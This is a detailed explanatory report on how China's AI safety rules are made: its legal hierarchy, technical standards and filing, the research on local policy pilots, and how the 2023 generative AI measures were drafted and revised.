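# How Chinese AI safety rules are made: provisional measures, standards committees and local pilots

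## Who makes AI rules in China and what kinds of rules there are

China has no single law on artificial intelligence. Companies that build or offer AI there are subject to general statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information, ministry rules on particular technologies, technical standards, and city and provincial ordinances. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide by practising lawyers, calls the ministries' approach "small-incision" legislation, meaning a narrow rule for each problem as it comes up. Since 2022 the ministries have issued separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and other synthetic media, generative AI, the labelling of AI-made content, and AI companions.

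China may later pass a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, promised in its 2026 legislative plan to "accelerate comprehensive legislation" on AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. The news outlet Caixin reported the same promise in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* in November 2026, after a press conference at the state planning agency, and added that China still had no unified national AI law. Scholars have written model laws, which have no legal force, but the government has not published a draft.

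### The rule-making bodies

The National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, makes laws. Its Standing Committee does much of this work, normally publishing a draft for at least 30 days of comment and passing it by simple majority. The State Council issues administrative regulations, which the premier signs. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), available in English from China Daily, is the basis for these powers and those of most of the bodies below.

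Ministries and similar agencies issue departmental rules, usually titled "measures" (办法) or "provisions". Those with "interim" or "trial" in the title are provisional but still binding. The most important issuer for AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data and coordinates cybersecurity work across the government. The CAC led most of the AI-specific rules. It also runs filing (备案), the procedure in which a company submits a public generative AI service to the authorities before launch. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes and regulates the AI industry and takes part in writing AI standards. In 2026, it and other departments jointly issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI work. Departments often issue rules jointly because, when a matter falls to two or more of them, the law requires them to either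 make the rule together or ask the State Council for a regulation.

National standards come from the Standardization Administration of China, which works under the market regulator. Technical committees draft them, and National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts most of the AI safety standards.

Provincial and city people's congresses pass local regulations, or ordinances. Local cyberspace offices, the CAC's counterparts below the national level, matter to AI companies mainly as examiners. Under the Guangzhou municipal government's filing guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the provincial office checks the papers and tests the model before passing the case to the national office.

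### What outranks what

Laws outrank State Council regulations, and both outrank ministry measures and local ordinances. A ministry may only carry out what a law or an act of the State Council already provides for, and Article 91 of the Legislation Law bars it from adding to anyone's obligations without such a basis. This partly explains why the AI measures rely so heavily on the Cybersecurity Law and the laws on data and personal information, even though Chinese legislators did not write those laws with chatbots in mind.

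Neither ministry measures nor local ordinances automatically outrank the other. If they conflict on the same matter and it is unclear which applies, the State Council considers the question. It can decide in favour of the ordinance itself, but if it favours the ministry's measures, it must refer the matter to the NPC Standing Committee for a decision. On paper, this puts a city whose ordinance conflicts with a ministry's measures in a stronger position than one might expect. Special economic zones such as Xiamen have even more freedom. With the NPC's authorisation, they may adapt national laws, and the adapted version prevails inside the zone.

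The Legislation Law also allows a rule to be tried at a lower rank first. Localities may legislate on most matters that national legislation does not yet cover, but their provisions lose effect where a later national law or regulation contradicts them. Ordinary cities may legislate on fewer subjects than provinces and need the province's approval. With the NPC's authorisation, the State Council may regulate a matter that properly needs a law, but it must ask for the law once the regulation has been tested in practice and conditions are ripe. When the need is urgent, a local government may issue its own rule, but to keep the rule's measures in force after two years it must ask the local people's congress for an ordinance. The state news magazine Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI, describing local legislation as a way of scouting the path for later, more forward-looking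 safety rules. This is the magazine's account of the ordinances' purpose, and it does not establish whether national rule-makers copy from them.

Standards have their own law, the *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), translated by SESEC, a European standards project in China. Companies must implement mandatory national standards, which carry the prefix GB, and may not supply a product or service that fails one. The state only "encourages" the use of recommended standards, which carry the prefix GB/T. TC260 also publishes documents in its own name that are not national standards.

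The table lists instruments roughly from strongest to weakest. The Legislation Law does not rank mandatory standards, so they are placed below ordinances for convenience.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Legal force | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Binding; only the constitution stands higher | Cybersecurity Law, with an AI clause since 2026 |
| State Council regulation | State Council | Binding, below laws | None in DLA Piper's list of AI instruments |
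| Ministry measures | CAC, MIIT and other agencies, often jointly | Binding nationwide | Interim measures on generative AI (2023) |
| Local ordinance | Local people's congresses | Binding in the locality | Drafts in Xiamen and Hangzhou (2026) |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | State Council, or a body with its authorisation | Binding through the Standardization Law | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-made content |
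| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standardization Administration | Voluntary on paper | GB/T 45654-2025, on generative AI services |
| Technical document | TC260 | None of its own | TC260-003 (2024), forerunner of GB/T 45654 |
| Practice guide | TC260 | Advice | Guide to emergency response for generative AI (2025) |
| Framework | TC260 | Statement of principles and risks | AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025) |

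The two local drafts appear in the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a monthly on AI regulation from the law firm Merits & Tree. Both are ordinances to promote the AI industry, which matters when an official describes local legislation as a testing ground for safety rules.

A rule's title does not always show its legal rank. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), describes the AI rules below the statutes as a mixture of departmental rules and "normative documents" (规范性文件). A departmental rule needs a decision by a ministerial meeting, an order signed by the minister and publication in an official gazette. Normative documents are lower-ranking documents that agencies issue without those steps.

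A single requirement often draws on rules of several ranks. The labelling measures that took effect in September 2025 require providers to mark AI-made content both visibly and in the file's metadata, and a mandatory standard that took effect the same day sets out how to do it. Emergency response also involves more than one rank, though the division is less neat. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation with an office in Beijing, summarised TC260's practice guide on the subject in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. The guide covers three types of incident (harmful content, data leaks or tampering, and attacks on the system), sorts them into four levels of severity, and has companies notify regulators of significant ones. A practice guide cannot create a duty to notify, but for cybersecurity incidents Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law already imposes one on every network operator. TC260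 added the grading scheme and the procedure.

### How a recommended standard comes to bind

The interim measures on generative AI require certain providers, broadly those whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people, to carry out a safety assessment and to file. In early 2024, TC260 published a technical document, TC260-003, that sets out what counts as passing. The AGORA database reproduces it in English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. TC260 chose a technical document over a national standard because companies urgently needed something to comply with, as SESEC explained at the time, and because a technical document does not require an open call for drafters. Companies that filed were to assess themselves against it and submit the report.

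The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 took over the role in November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is a translation of the standard by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its introduction gives the purpose as supporting "filing and registration management, testing, and evaluation", and its scope clause offers the text to regulators as a reference. Legally binding measures require an assessment, a committee's standard sets out what to assess, and an official consults that standard when deciding whether to give the service a filing number. If the provincial office is not satisfied, the company revises its papers or its model and applies again. No law obliges the company to follow the standard, but a company that ignores it has to persuade the examiner some other way.

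Regulators enforce the filing requirement. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and local offices had registered another 435 applications that run on models already on file. In April 2026 the CAC opened a national campaign against unlawful AI applications, including those with missing filings. Merits & Tree reported that the regulator had acted against more than 14,000 AI products by July, though that total covers all kinds of violations, not only missing filings.

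In a second, less noticed route, a company that advertises its conformity with a GB/T standard in effect makes the standard binding on itself. Article 27 of the Standardization Law requires companies to disclose which standards they follow, and their products and services must then meet the technical requirements in those standards. Companies that fail to meet them face civil liability under Article 36.

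Examiners don't necessarily check every requirement. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questioned whether the stricter parts of GB/T 45654 can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. A recommended standard probably constrains companies most on points that an official can test from a trial account, and less on what happens inside the company.

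### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

In October 2025 the NPC Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026, to add an article on AI. The new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and supervision, and promote the use of AI (CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026).

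The subject of every verb in Article 20 is "the state". Article 27 of the same law instead begins with "Network operators shall", which gives companies something to comply with. Article 20 also sits in the chapter on support and promotion, not in the chapters on operators' duties. In its newsletter, Concordia AI accordingly read the clause as a policy signal that created no new binding obligations for developers. The amendment did affect AI companies by raising the fines for breaches of existing cybersecurity obligations and extending the law's reach abroad, as the Library of Congress (2026) noted in *China*.

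The Legal 500 attaches more importance to Article 20, describing it as a legislative basis for later AI rules. This matters because Article 91 of the Legislation Law requires a ministry to base any new duty on a higher act, and ministries can now cite Article 20's sentence about strengthening AI supervision. It is hard to tell how much such a general sentence can authorize, but its first use will probably be to support ministry rules.

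### What *anquan* means

Translators disagree on how to describe the supervision in Article 20. CSET translates the phrase as "security supervision", DLA Piper as "safety oversight", and Concordia AI as "safety/security oversight". The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, which in English usually means protection from accidents, and security, which usually means protection from attackers. Translations of GB/T 45654 also differ. Its official English title uses "security", while CSET's translators chose "safety" on the grounds that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage.

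Some of these rules cover things that neither English word suggests. CSET's introduction to the draft of that standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, described the main aim as keeping AI systems from producing content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography, defamation and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. A companion draft on training data, CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, uses the same word for protecting people's physical safety, preventing disinformation and censoring political criticism.

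This matters most for understanding how much attention China gives to frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable AI, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. The number of Chinese "AI safety" standards is a poor measure of that attention, and the specific risks each document lists are a better guide than its use of the word *anquan*. For example, the whole emergency response guide is about *anquan*, but Concordia AI found only brief references in it to AI-driven cyberattacks and nothing on loss of control.

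The rank of an instrument shows which body signed a requirement, but not whether the requirement began in a pilot (试点, an officially approved trial in one place or sector), a committee draft or a decision at the centre. It is not obvious that AI safety rules grew out of local trials, though research on Chinese policy-making has long stressed local experiment. Who changed the generative AI measures between the draft and the final text, and who drafts standards inside TC260? What must a company prove before it launches a service? Do city ordinances and supervised trials contribute to national rules, or do they mostly promote local industry? How many of the warnings about frontier risk in Chinese documents have become binding duties on developers, which foreign governments could use as a starting point in safety talks?

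## What research on Chinese policy experiments has found

By a policy experiment, Chinese officials usually mean trying a measure in some places, or for a limited time, before deciding whether to adopt it nationwide. They seldom mean a controlled trial in randomly chosen places. Economists and political scientists have studied this practice for decades, and many credit it with a good part of China's growth since 1978, when the Party began to let markets into a planned economy. The main studies do not cover AI, but they show how a measure can go from a trial to national law, how often that happens, and how far the trial's results should be trusted.

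### Experimentation under hierarchy

The standard account comes from the German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann. In *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (2008), he argued that reformers changed China's state-owned industry, despite strong vested interests, through a process that "legitimizes local initiative while maintaining ultimate hierarchical control".

In the textbook order of policy-making, officials study a problem, pass a law and then carry it out. Heilmann's process moves the carrying out to near the beginning:

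1. The centre, meaning the Party leadership and the ministries in Beijing, sets an aim and leaves the means open.
2. Localities or ministries try solutions. Local officials often start before they have formal approval, and a patron higher up makes this less risky.
3. The centre picks the trials it considers successful and holds them up as models to officials from elsewhere.
4. More places adopt the measure, which Chinese officials call going "from point to surface" (由点到面).
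5. Ministries or the legislature write the measure into national rules. Trials that the centre does not pick mostly just stop spreading, and hardly anyone announces their end.

Heilmann thought it nearly meaningless to sort such experiments into bottom-up and top-down, since most have a strong element of both. This makes it harder to say whether an AI requirement came from a pilot or from the central government. A city may have written the requirement while Beijing decided that it should spread, so the source of the content and the decision to spread it have to be traced separately.

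Heilmann distinguished three forms of policy experiment, not all of which happen in a city. Experimental regulation is a provisional rule that a ministry or legislature issues for trial. Experimental points are pilots (试点). Experimental zones are whole areas with wide discretion to try many policies together, such as the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone. Judging by their title, the interim measures on generative AI are experimental regulation. AI rules could therefore fit Heilmann's model even if no local pilots preceded them.

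### How China got a bankruptcy law

Bankruptcy reform, one of Heilmann's cases, involved all three forms of policy experiment. Work on a national bankruptcy rule began in 1983, when debts were mounting at state-owned enterprises, according to the Tokyo Foundation's *Made in China 2025 and the Role of Policy Experimentation* (2023). State firms also provided many public goods at the time, so letting them fail would have affected much more than their creditors.

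In December 1986 the NPC Standing Committee passed the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Enterprise Bankruptcy* "for trial implementation". It covered only state-owned enterprises and did not take effect until late 1988, because legislators had tied its start date to another law on state industry that did not yet exist. Meanwhile, Shenzhen issued its own bankruptcy rules for companies with foreign investment. In the 1990s the government made 111 cities pilots for state-sector bankruptcies, but such bankruptcies were not confined to those cities. Of the more than 3,060 state-owned enterprises that went bankrupt in 1997, only 675 were in the pilot cities.

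The legislature passed a permanent law in 2006, which took effect in 2007 and also applied to private companies. The law came 24 years after the first efforts. During that time, the central government set goals and priorities and left much of the method to localities.

In Heilmann's account, the trials were only part of what produced the reform. Until the mid-1990s, experiments in the state sector left the firms' political protection and financial privileges intact, and he conceded that one might call them wasteful in narrow efficiency terms. But they gave officials and managers practice with new methods and wore down the opposition. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 and the negotiations over joining the World Trade Organization then provided the push for larger reforms. Even in a model case, then, a long series of trials may explain why the government was ready to act, but the timing may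 depend on an external shock.

Heilmann (2008) also found, in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, that experiments worked best where elites could profit from the result and largely failed to provide social goods. This matters for safety rules. A city that tries out a subsidy for AI companies gains investment if the trial works, but with a stricter safety test it bears the burden while most of the people protected live elsewhere.

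Yuen Yuen Ang, another political scientist, described much the same arrangement as "directed improvisation", in which local officials improvise within limits the centre sets. For this to work, Ang argues, localities must produce policies that really differ from one another, and the centre needs clear benchmarks for telling good trials from bad ones. Places must also be able to develop their own specialities while competing with and learning from each other, which Ang calls niche creation.

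### What pilots teach the central government

In *Policy Experimentation in China* (Journal of Political Economy, 2025), the economists Shaoda Wang and David Y. Yang tested how well the central government learns from pilots. They reported that most pilots took place in favourable locations, that local politicians made efforts that nobody repeated when the policy went national, and that the central government did not fully allow for this when it interpreted the results. The figures below are from the earlier working paper, Wang and Yang (2021).

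One study covers 633 policy experiments run by 98 central ministries and commissions, identified from 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 that contain the Chinese terms for pilots or experimental zones. The average experiment lasted a little over two years, and about 54% became national policy.

Wang and Yang checked whether the pilot sites were typical by comparing their GDP per person in the year before the pilot with that of places left out. In 80.7% of the experiments the pilot sites were richer. The difference was statistically significant, at the lenient 10% level, in about half of all experiments. They compared city and county pilot sites only with other cities and counties in the same province, so the coast being richer than the interior can't fully explain the result. China's carbon trading pilot, which began in 2011, fits this pattern. It ran in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai,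 Shenzhen, Chongqing, Guangdong and Hubei, all among the most developed parts of the country, and went national in 2021 after that single round.

There are innocent reasons to start in rich places. A complicated policy may need a capable local government, or Beijing may have already made up its mind and want a smooth start. Neither explanation fits the data well. Experiments involving few ministries were slightly more skewed towards rich sites than complex ones. The skew was also larger where the centre had not set a timetable for national adoption, which is where it had most to learn. (For nearly a third of the experiments it had set such a timetable before the pilot began, so these were closer to a phased introduction than to a test.)

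Politicians' careers and connections also help explain where experiments take place. Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22.3% higher chance of promotion for the local politician, and cities took on more experiments when their leaders had more to gain from one. When an official who had worked in a province became a minister, the ministry assigned 28.8% more experiments to that province. Wang and Yang estimate that such incentives account for nearly half of the bias towards rich places.

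Local governments running pilots spent about 5% more on the policy area under trial. When a policy went national, places that had not been pilots did not raise their spending in the same way. A pilot can therefore succeed partly because of money and attention that the rest of the country won't get.

It was hardest to establish whether Beijing allows for this when it judges a pilot. Wang and Yang looked for chance events that could improve a pilot's results but were unrelated to the policy. One was a jump in some counties' land revenue, caused by local terrain and national interest rates. If a pilot county's land revenue doubled in this way, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. The effect is small for a single county, but it would be zero if Beijing were judging only the policy. Across policies that went national, the estimated effect on local economic growth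 was 74% smaller outside the pilot sites than it had been inside them.

Longer and more varied pilots can correct some of this. Between 2003 and 2013, the government tested having provinces manage county finances directly, bypassing the cities in between, in more than 1,100 counties. The first counties were well-off and did well. Poorer counties fared worse after the change, and Wang and Yang calculate that extending it nationwide would have produced winners and losers but no net gain. Beijing ended the trial in 2015 without extending it, so here a slow pilot that eventually reached poor counties may have worked as intended.

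Two features of the study limit how far its findings apply to AI. It measures success mostly by economic growth, which is a poor test of a safety rule. It also includes only experiments that the centre had already endorsed, which leaves out local initiatives that were never endorsed. Those may start in quite different places. *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* (Chen, Li and Zhu, 2024) found that the early adopters of bottom-up reforms were typically politically peripheral counties, where weak central oversight left room to take risks. Frontier AI rules seem very unlikely to start this way, because the companies that develop the most capable models are not in remote counties and the cyberspace authorities watch them closely.

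### Where policy ideas start

A second dataset includes local ideas whether or not Beijing endorsed them. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) followed 115,679 policies through 3.7 million Chinese policy documents and government work reports from 2004 to 2020. They identified each policy by its keywords, looked for the government body that first used those keywords, and traced which others took them up.

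About 80% of the policy ideas first appeared at the local level. Of these, around two-thirds spread to several other prefectures (the tier of government between province and county, which includes most large cities) within three years, and nearly a quarter ended up in national pilots or directives. A little under a fifth of all the ideas therefore began locally and then became national, so the system is less bottom-up than the 80% figure alone suggests.

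The first use of a keyword is also an imperfect sign of who had the idea, since a city office may be writing down what a minister said at a closed meeting. Much of the content of an AI safety rule is in technical details, such as how many test questions a model must answer, which a search for policy keywords would probably miss.

Luo and colleagues found that individual officials explained five times as much of the variation in innovation as places did. They could separate the two because China regularly moves officials between localities. Other governments adopted a policy about 40% less often once the politician who created it had left office. Cities were also less likely to copy each other when their leaders were of similar age and background, and so competed for the same promotions.

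The pattern changed from 2013, soon after Xi Jinping took power. The share of local policies that had come from the centre rose by about 30%, and the average central directive reached nearly three times as many prefectures as before. Local governments became twice as likely to copy a central text word for word. Before 2013, an official who was one standard deviation more innovative than average had about an 8% better chance of promotion. Afterwards that advantage disappeared, and officials who complied quickly and thoroughly with central orders gained a similar one.

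Luo and colleagues estimate that centrally driven industrial policies were 18–22% less well matched to local industry, at a cost of about ¥400 billion a year in lost output. Their examples include wind farms built on central orders in provinces with little wind. In the earlier working paper, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) acknowledge that decentralisation also causes distortions because officials compete, but they put the costs of centralising well above the benefits.

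That verdict does not apply to AI safety, because wind varies from province to province, while a chatbot launched in Hangzhou is available in Gansu the same day. Beijing loses little local knowledge by setting a single rule for chatbots, and companies would find a patchwork of city rules hard to follow. The evidence on incentives does apply. If officials advance by complying, few will want to be first with a safety requirement that Beijing has not asked for. But the data end in 2020, before the AI rules that began in 2022, so applying this evidence to AI safety is still an extrapolation.

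### Has Xi Jinping ended the experiments?

In the process Heilmann described, the centre chose the aims and localities devised the means. Under Xi, the Party has stressed "top-level design" (顶层设计), the central planning of reform, which gives the centre a larger part in both. According to the Tokyo Foundation, Xi has also said that officials must carry out State Council decisions without compromise and without "creative practices" of their own.

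*Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* (Heffer and Schubert, 2023) examined more than 3,000 regulatory documents that ten city governments issued between 2010 and 2019, and counted those that authorised, called for or built on local trials. The share of such documents dipped in every city at some point between 2012 and 2014, but the general trend over the decade was upward, with a slight decline in only one city. The paper disputes the conclusion of many scholars that local experimentation was in decline because officials had less discretion and an anti-corruption campaign had made them afraid of standing out.

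The available counts point in different directions partly because they count different things.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heilmann, cited by the Tokyo Foundation | National documents on economic reform with experiments in the title | About 30% in the 1980s and 1990s, over 20% in 2003, no more than 10% since 2015 |
| Wang and Yang | New pilots approved by the centre | Peak of 76 in 2013, then down by nearly half by 2020 |
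| Heffer and Schubert | City regulations that call for or build on trials | Up overall between 2010 and 2019 |
| Luo and colleagues | Share of local policies that came from the centre | Up by about 30% after 2013 |

These results are compatible. Beijing could be starting fewer new pilots while city governments use the language of experiment more often, since they now have orders to do so. Heffer and Schubert give roughly this explanation. They argue that the central government permitted officials to experiment in the early reform period, rewarded them for it from about 2004, and under Xi punishes them if they don't. Under a 2019 Party notice on evaluating officials, for instance, those who lack "entrepreneurial spirit" or avoid trouble cannot get a good rating. Heffer and Schubert call the result "experimentation under pressure".

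Heffer and Schubert's evidence for this motive is weaker than their evidence for the trend, because it rests on two cities' attempts to attract foreign investment. In Foshan, a wealthy city in Guangdong, the commerce bureau advertised government jobs for foreigners in 2013 and asked for approval three months later. The Ministry of Commerce then presented the scheme as an example to follow. Ganzhou, in a poorer region with little history of such experiments, tried out a tax policy under a cautious 59-year-old official who was close to retirement. If even he felt he had to experiment, the pressure must be considerable. But Heffer and Schubert admit that two cases cannot support big claims. Counting documents is also problematic when officials have been told to innovate, because some of the extra "experiments" may exist mainly on paper.

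Tsai and Lin (2022), in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, offer another model of policymaking in the Xi era, which they call "nationwide coordinated work" (全国一盘棋, literally "the whole country as one game of chess"). The centre first issues a national document. Localities adapt it to suit the role Beijing has given them and report problems back, and the centre revises its rules. Tsai and Lin's example is a campaign to promote start-ups, for which the State Council issued guidance in 2015. Beijing expected Fujian, which faces Taiwan, to use the campaign to attract young Taiwanese, and Guangdong to use it to attract high-tech companies.

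The feedback in these cases was quite specific. Guangdong's intellectual property office found that lawsuits took too long and that penalties were too low to deter anyone. It could not change national law, so it passed the complaint up through the provincial planning commission. At the end of 2019 the central authorities issued an opinion calling for shorter procedures and higher penalties. Guangdong's influence is hard to isolate, because other provinces had complained too and Tsai and Lin rely on interviews and on matching complaints to later clauses. Still, the sequence they describe may be the most useful one to look for in AI policy, because it allows local experience to shape a national rule that no locality invented.

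Some researchers see more continuity. *Institutionalized trial and error* (2025), a study of rural reform zones, argues that the zones still test serious reforms, although experiments now follow more formal rules. The Tokyo Foundation found that pilots continued under the industrial strategy Made in China 2025, one of Xi's most prominent central plans. Of the documents mentioning the plan, 51.8% at national level and 73.8% at city level also referred to pilots. Mentions are weak evidence, but they suggest that top-level design changed who controls experiments more than it abolished them.

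The disagreement is partly about what counts as an experiment. Heffer and Schubert note that most scholars reserve the word for something new to a place that results from local action. By that definition, a trial that Beijing orders, with the aim and most of the method already fixed, barely qualifies. It may still produce useful information about how to carry out a policy, but much less about whether to adopt it.

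### When experiments stop working

The political scientist John Yasuda asks why the Chinese system, which once solved problems well, now fails to solve some of them, regardless of Xi's leadership. He draws on more than 200 interviews in aviation, finance and food safety.

Chinese airlines had a terrible accident record in the 1990s. The aviation regulator took firm central control, tried out new training and checklists, and brought accident rates well below the world average. It then turned to flight delays. In 2013 it began a trial at eight airports that let planes take off without a guaranteed landing slot. More flights left on time but then circled over their destinations, some for hours. The regulator tried other things, including compensation for passengers, but average delays rose by 50% in 2017.

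Yasuda blames two changes in the kind of problem officials faced. The first is complexity, meaning that the parts of a system affect one another, so fixing departures at one airport causes congestion at the next. The second is ambiguity, meaning that officials have several competing goals and no agreed way of trading them off. Safety had been a single clear goal, but punctuality had to be balanced against safety and the number of flights. The military, which controlled at least 70% of the airspace, was not part of the experiment. Air traffic controllers who feared dismissal had no reason to try anything new.

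According to Yasuda, how an experiment fails depends on who runs it. When one central agency is in charge, as in aviation, too few alternatives emerge. When several central agencies share control, they struggle to learn which trials worked. For example, financial regulators repeatedly set up stock exchange boards for start-ups that relaxed the entry requirements but kept state approval of listings. When a board disappointed, nobody could tell whether the looser requirements or the state approval was at fault, and regulators tried much the same design again. When local governments run the trials, they produce incompatible standards. The north-western region of Ningxia would not pilot a greenhouse design that had worked in Shandong, partly because it hoped its own would become the national model.

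AI has both of the features that Yasuda describes. A single model can end up in thousands of products, and Beijing pursues rapid industry growth alongside the goals covered by *anquan*, which are as different as censorship and physical safety. It is less clear which kind of failure to expect. The CAC's leading role makes AI somewhat like aviation, but the CAC's overlap with MIIT and other ministries is more like finance.

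Yasuda's argument has a gap when applied to safety rules, however. Delays are easy to measure, but for the worst risks from AI, a trial in which nothing goes wrong provides very little evidence that the rule works, because probably nothing would have gone wrong without it either.

### Four predictions about AI rules

The research supports some expectations about where AI safety requirements come from. They are worth stating in a form that the evidence could contradict.

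1. **National texts come first.** Safety duties should appear in ministry measures or TC260 documents before they appear in local rules, and city AI ordinances should mostly promote industry and repeat national safety requirements. A national duty that closely follows an earlier local one would count against this.
2. **Beijing experiments mainly on its own rules.** Provisional measures and technical documents should change after companies and examiners have worked with them, and some should then move up in rank. Changes made before a rule takes effect don't count, since those come from consultation and not from trial. If later versions show no trace of experience in use, "interim" is little more than a label.
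3. **AI pilots and sandboxes flatter the policies they test.** Most should be in rich cities with strong AI companies, and official reports should describe successes. Sites in poorer places, published failures, or a pass mark fixed in advance that a trial could miss would all be evidence to the contrary.
4. **Rules on frontier risk owe the least to local trials.** Local officials earn little credit for preventing a rare disaster, and a short pilot can hardly show that they did. Warnings about such risks should therefore enter through experts and committees, and become binding only if the centre decides that they should. A city that tested models for dangerous capabilities, followed by a national requirement to do the same, would show this prediction to be wrong.

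## How the generative AI measures were drafted and revised

The interim measures on generative AI are China's main binding rules for chatbots and image generators. They took effect on 15 August 2023, four months after the CAC published a draft. The CAC could move that fast partly because it reused tools from two rules it had recently written for other kinds of algorithms.

### Two rules before ChatGPT

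In August 2021 the CAC published a draft rule on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what people see in a news or video feed. It signed the final rule with three other agencies that December, and the rule took effect in March 2022. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Sheehan found that the Party was originally worried about Toutiao, a news app in which an algorithm picked the stories. Under the rule, platforms must be able to intervene manually so that trending topic lists match official values. Users may switch recommendations off, and companies must protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets.

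The next rule covers "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, audio or video that an algorithm generates or alters. Face-swap videos had drawn officials' attention to deepfakes, so the rule focuses on labels, real-name registration and the consent of people whose faces or voices are edited. The CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security signed it on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

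On paper, the new rule already covered most of what ChatGPT does, but CAC officials still thought it insufficient (Sheehan 2023, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*). Labels help against fake videos but do less about the problems of a general-purpose system that writes text, and the rule applied only to services provided over the internet. The CAC therefore began drafting a third rule with nearly the same scope.

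All three rules use the algorithm registry, which the CAC created in the first of them. Developers of algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must report how they train and use them, including which datasets they train them on, and the CAC publishes a short version of each filing. Developers must also write a security self-assessment. At first, some companies had to make more than five filings for one app. When CAC staff first met companies to discuss the filings, the staff reportedly understood so little of the technology that the companies resorted to explaining it with metaphors. Sheehan compares the registry to scaffolding because any ministry can use it in a later rule without designing a new procedure.

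The security assessment is older than any of the AI rules. Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to the CAC's 2017 rules on online news and its 2018 rules on internet services that could sway public opinion. The generative AI draft cites the 2018 rules by name. The main requirement a company must meet before launching a chatbot therefore came from the central regulator, which designed it to control online opinion before chatbots were a concern. Neither Zhang nor Sheehan describes a pilot as part of that history.

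### How ideas reach the text

Sheehan takes a term or requirement from a finished rule and looks for its earlier appearances in state media, scholarship and company publications. The resulting model, which Sheehan calls the "policy funnel", has four layers. The first is a change in the world, such as a new technology or a scandal. In the second, Party ideology and Xi Jinping's stated priorities determine whether officials see the change as a problem, and of what kind. In the third, scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over what to do about it. In the fourth, ministries write the rule. Ideas can also go back up the funnel, and Sheehan stresses that the real process is often ad hoc.

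The clause on workers' schedules, for example, followed a 2020 magazine article about how delivery apps' algorithms exploited couriers and put them in danger. The article drew on research by Chinese sociologists of labour and caused a public outcry. Within a year, the CAC had added protections for such workers to a rule it had begun drafting because of news feeds. Companies also influence the wording of rules. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, popularised "deep synthesis" as a blander term for deepfakes, and regulators adopted it.

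Among the ministries, the CAC has mostly led. It raises its concerns with the Party's Central Committee, which in December 2020 called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Once the CAC has approval, it writes a draft, often with help from experts at other ministries' think tanks, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) under MIIT. Other ministries sign the final version, which gives them a stake in enforcing it. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had personally directed any of these rules.

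Sheehan's funnel has no layer for local pilots, but this is weak evidence that pilots did not matter, because the study excluded local regulations. Working back from finished clauses is also biased toward ideas that succeeded. Without a count of the proposals that ministries ignored, scholars and journalists may look more influential than they are. The method is much stronger on single clauses, where it can show a plausible path from a magazine article to a legal duty.

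### What changed between April and July 2023

The CAC alone published the generative AI draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. Cai Peng of the law firm Zhong Lun later set the draft and the final text side by side in Chinese, and Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated the draft into English. The main differences are these:

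| Subject | Draft (April 2023) | Final text (July 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China (wording disputed) | Services to the public in mainland China; research and in-house use expressly exempt |
| Security assessment | Every generative AI service offered to the public | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
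| Training data | Provider must ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Correction | Prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar means | Stop and remove illegal content promptly, correct the model, report to the authorities; no three-month deadline |
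| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warning, suspension or termination, and a fine of ¥10,000 to ¥100,000 | Warning or suspension; no fine |
| User data | No profiling of users | No ban on profiling, but no collecting of unnecessary personal information |
| Dependence on the service | Guard against it in all users | Guard against it in minors |
| Support for industry | One general article | Several provisions, including on chips, shared computing power and public training data |

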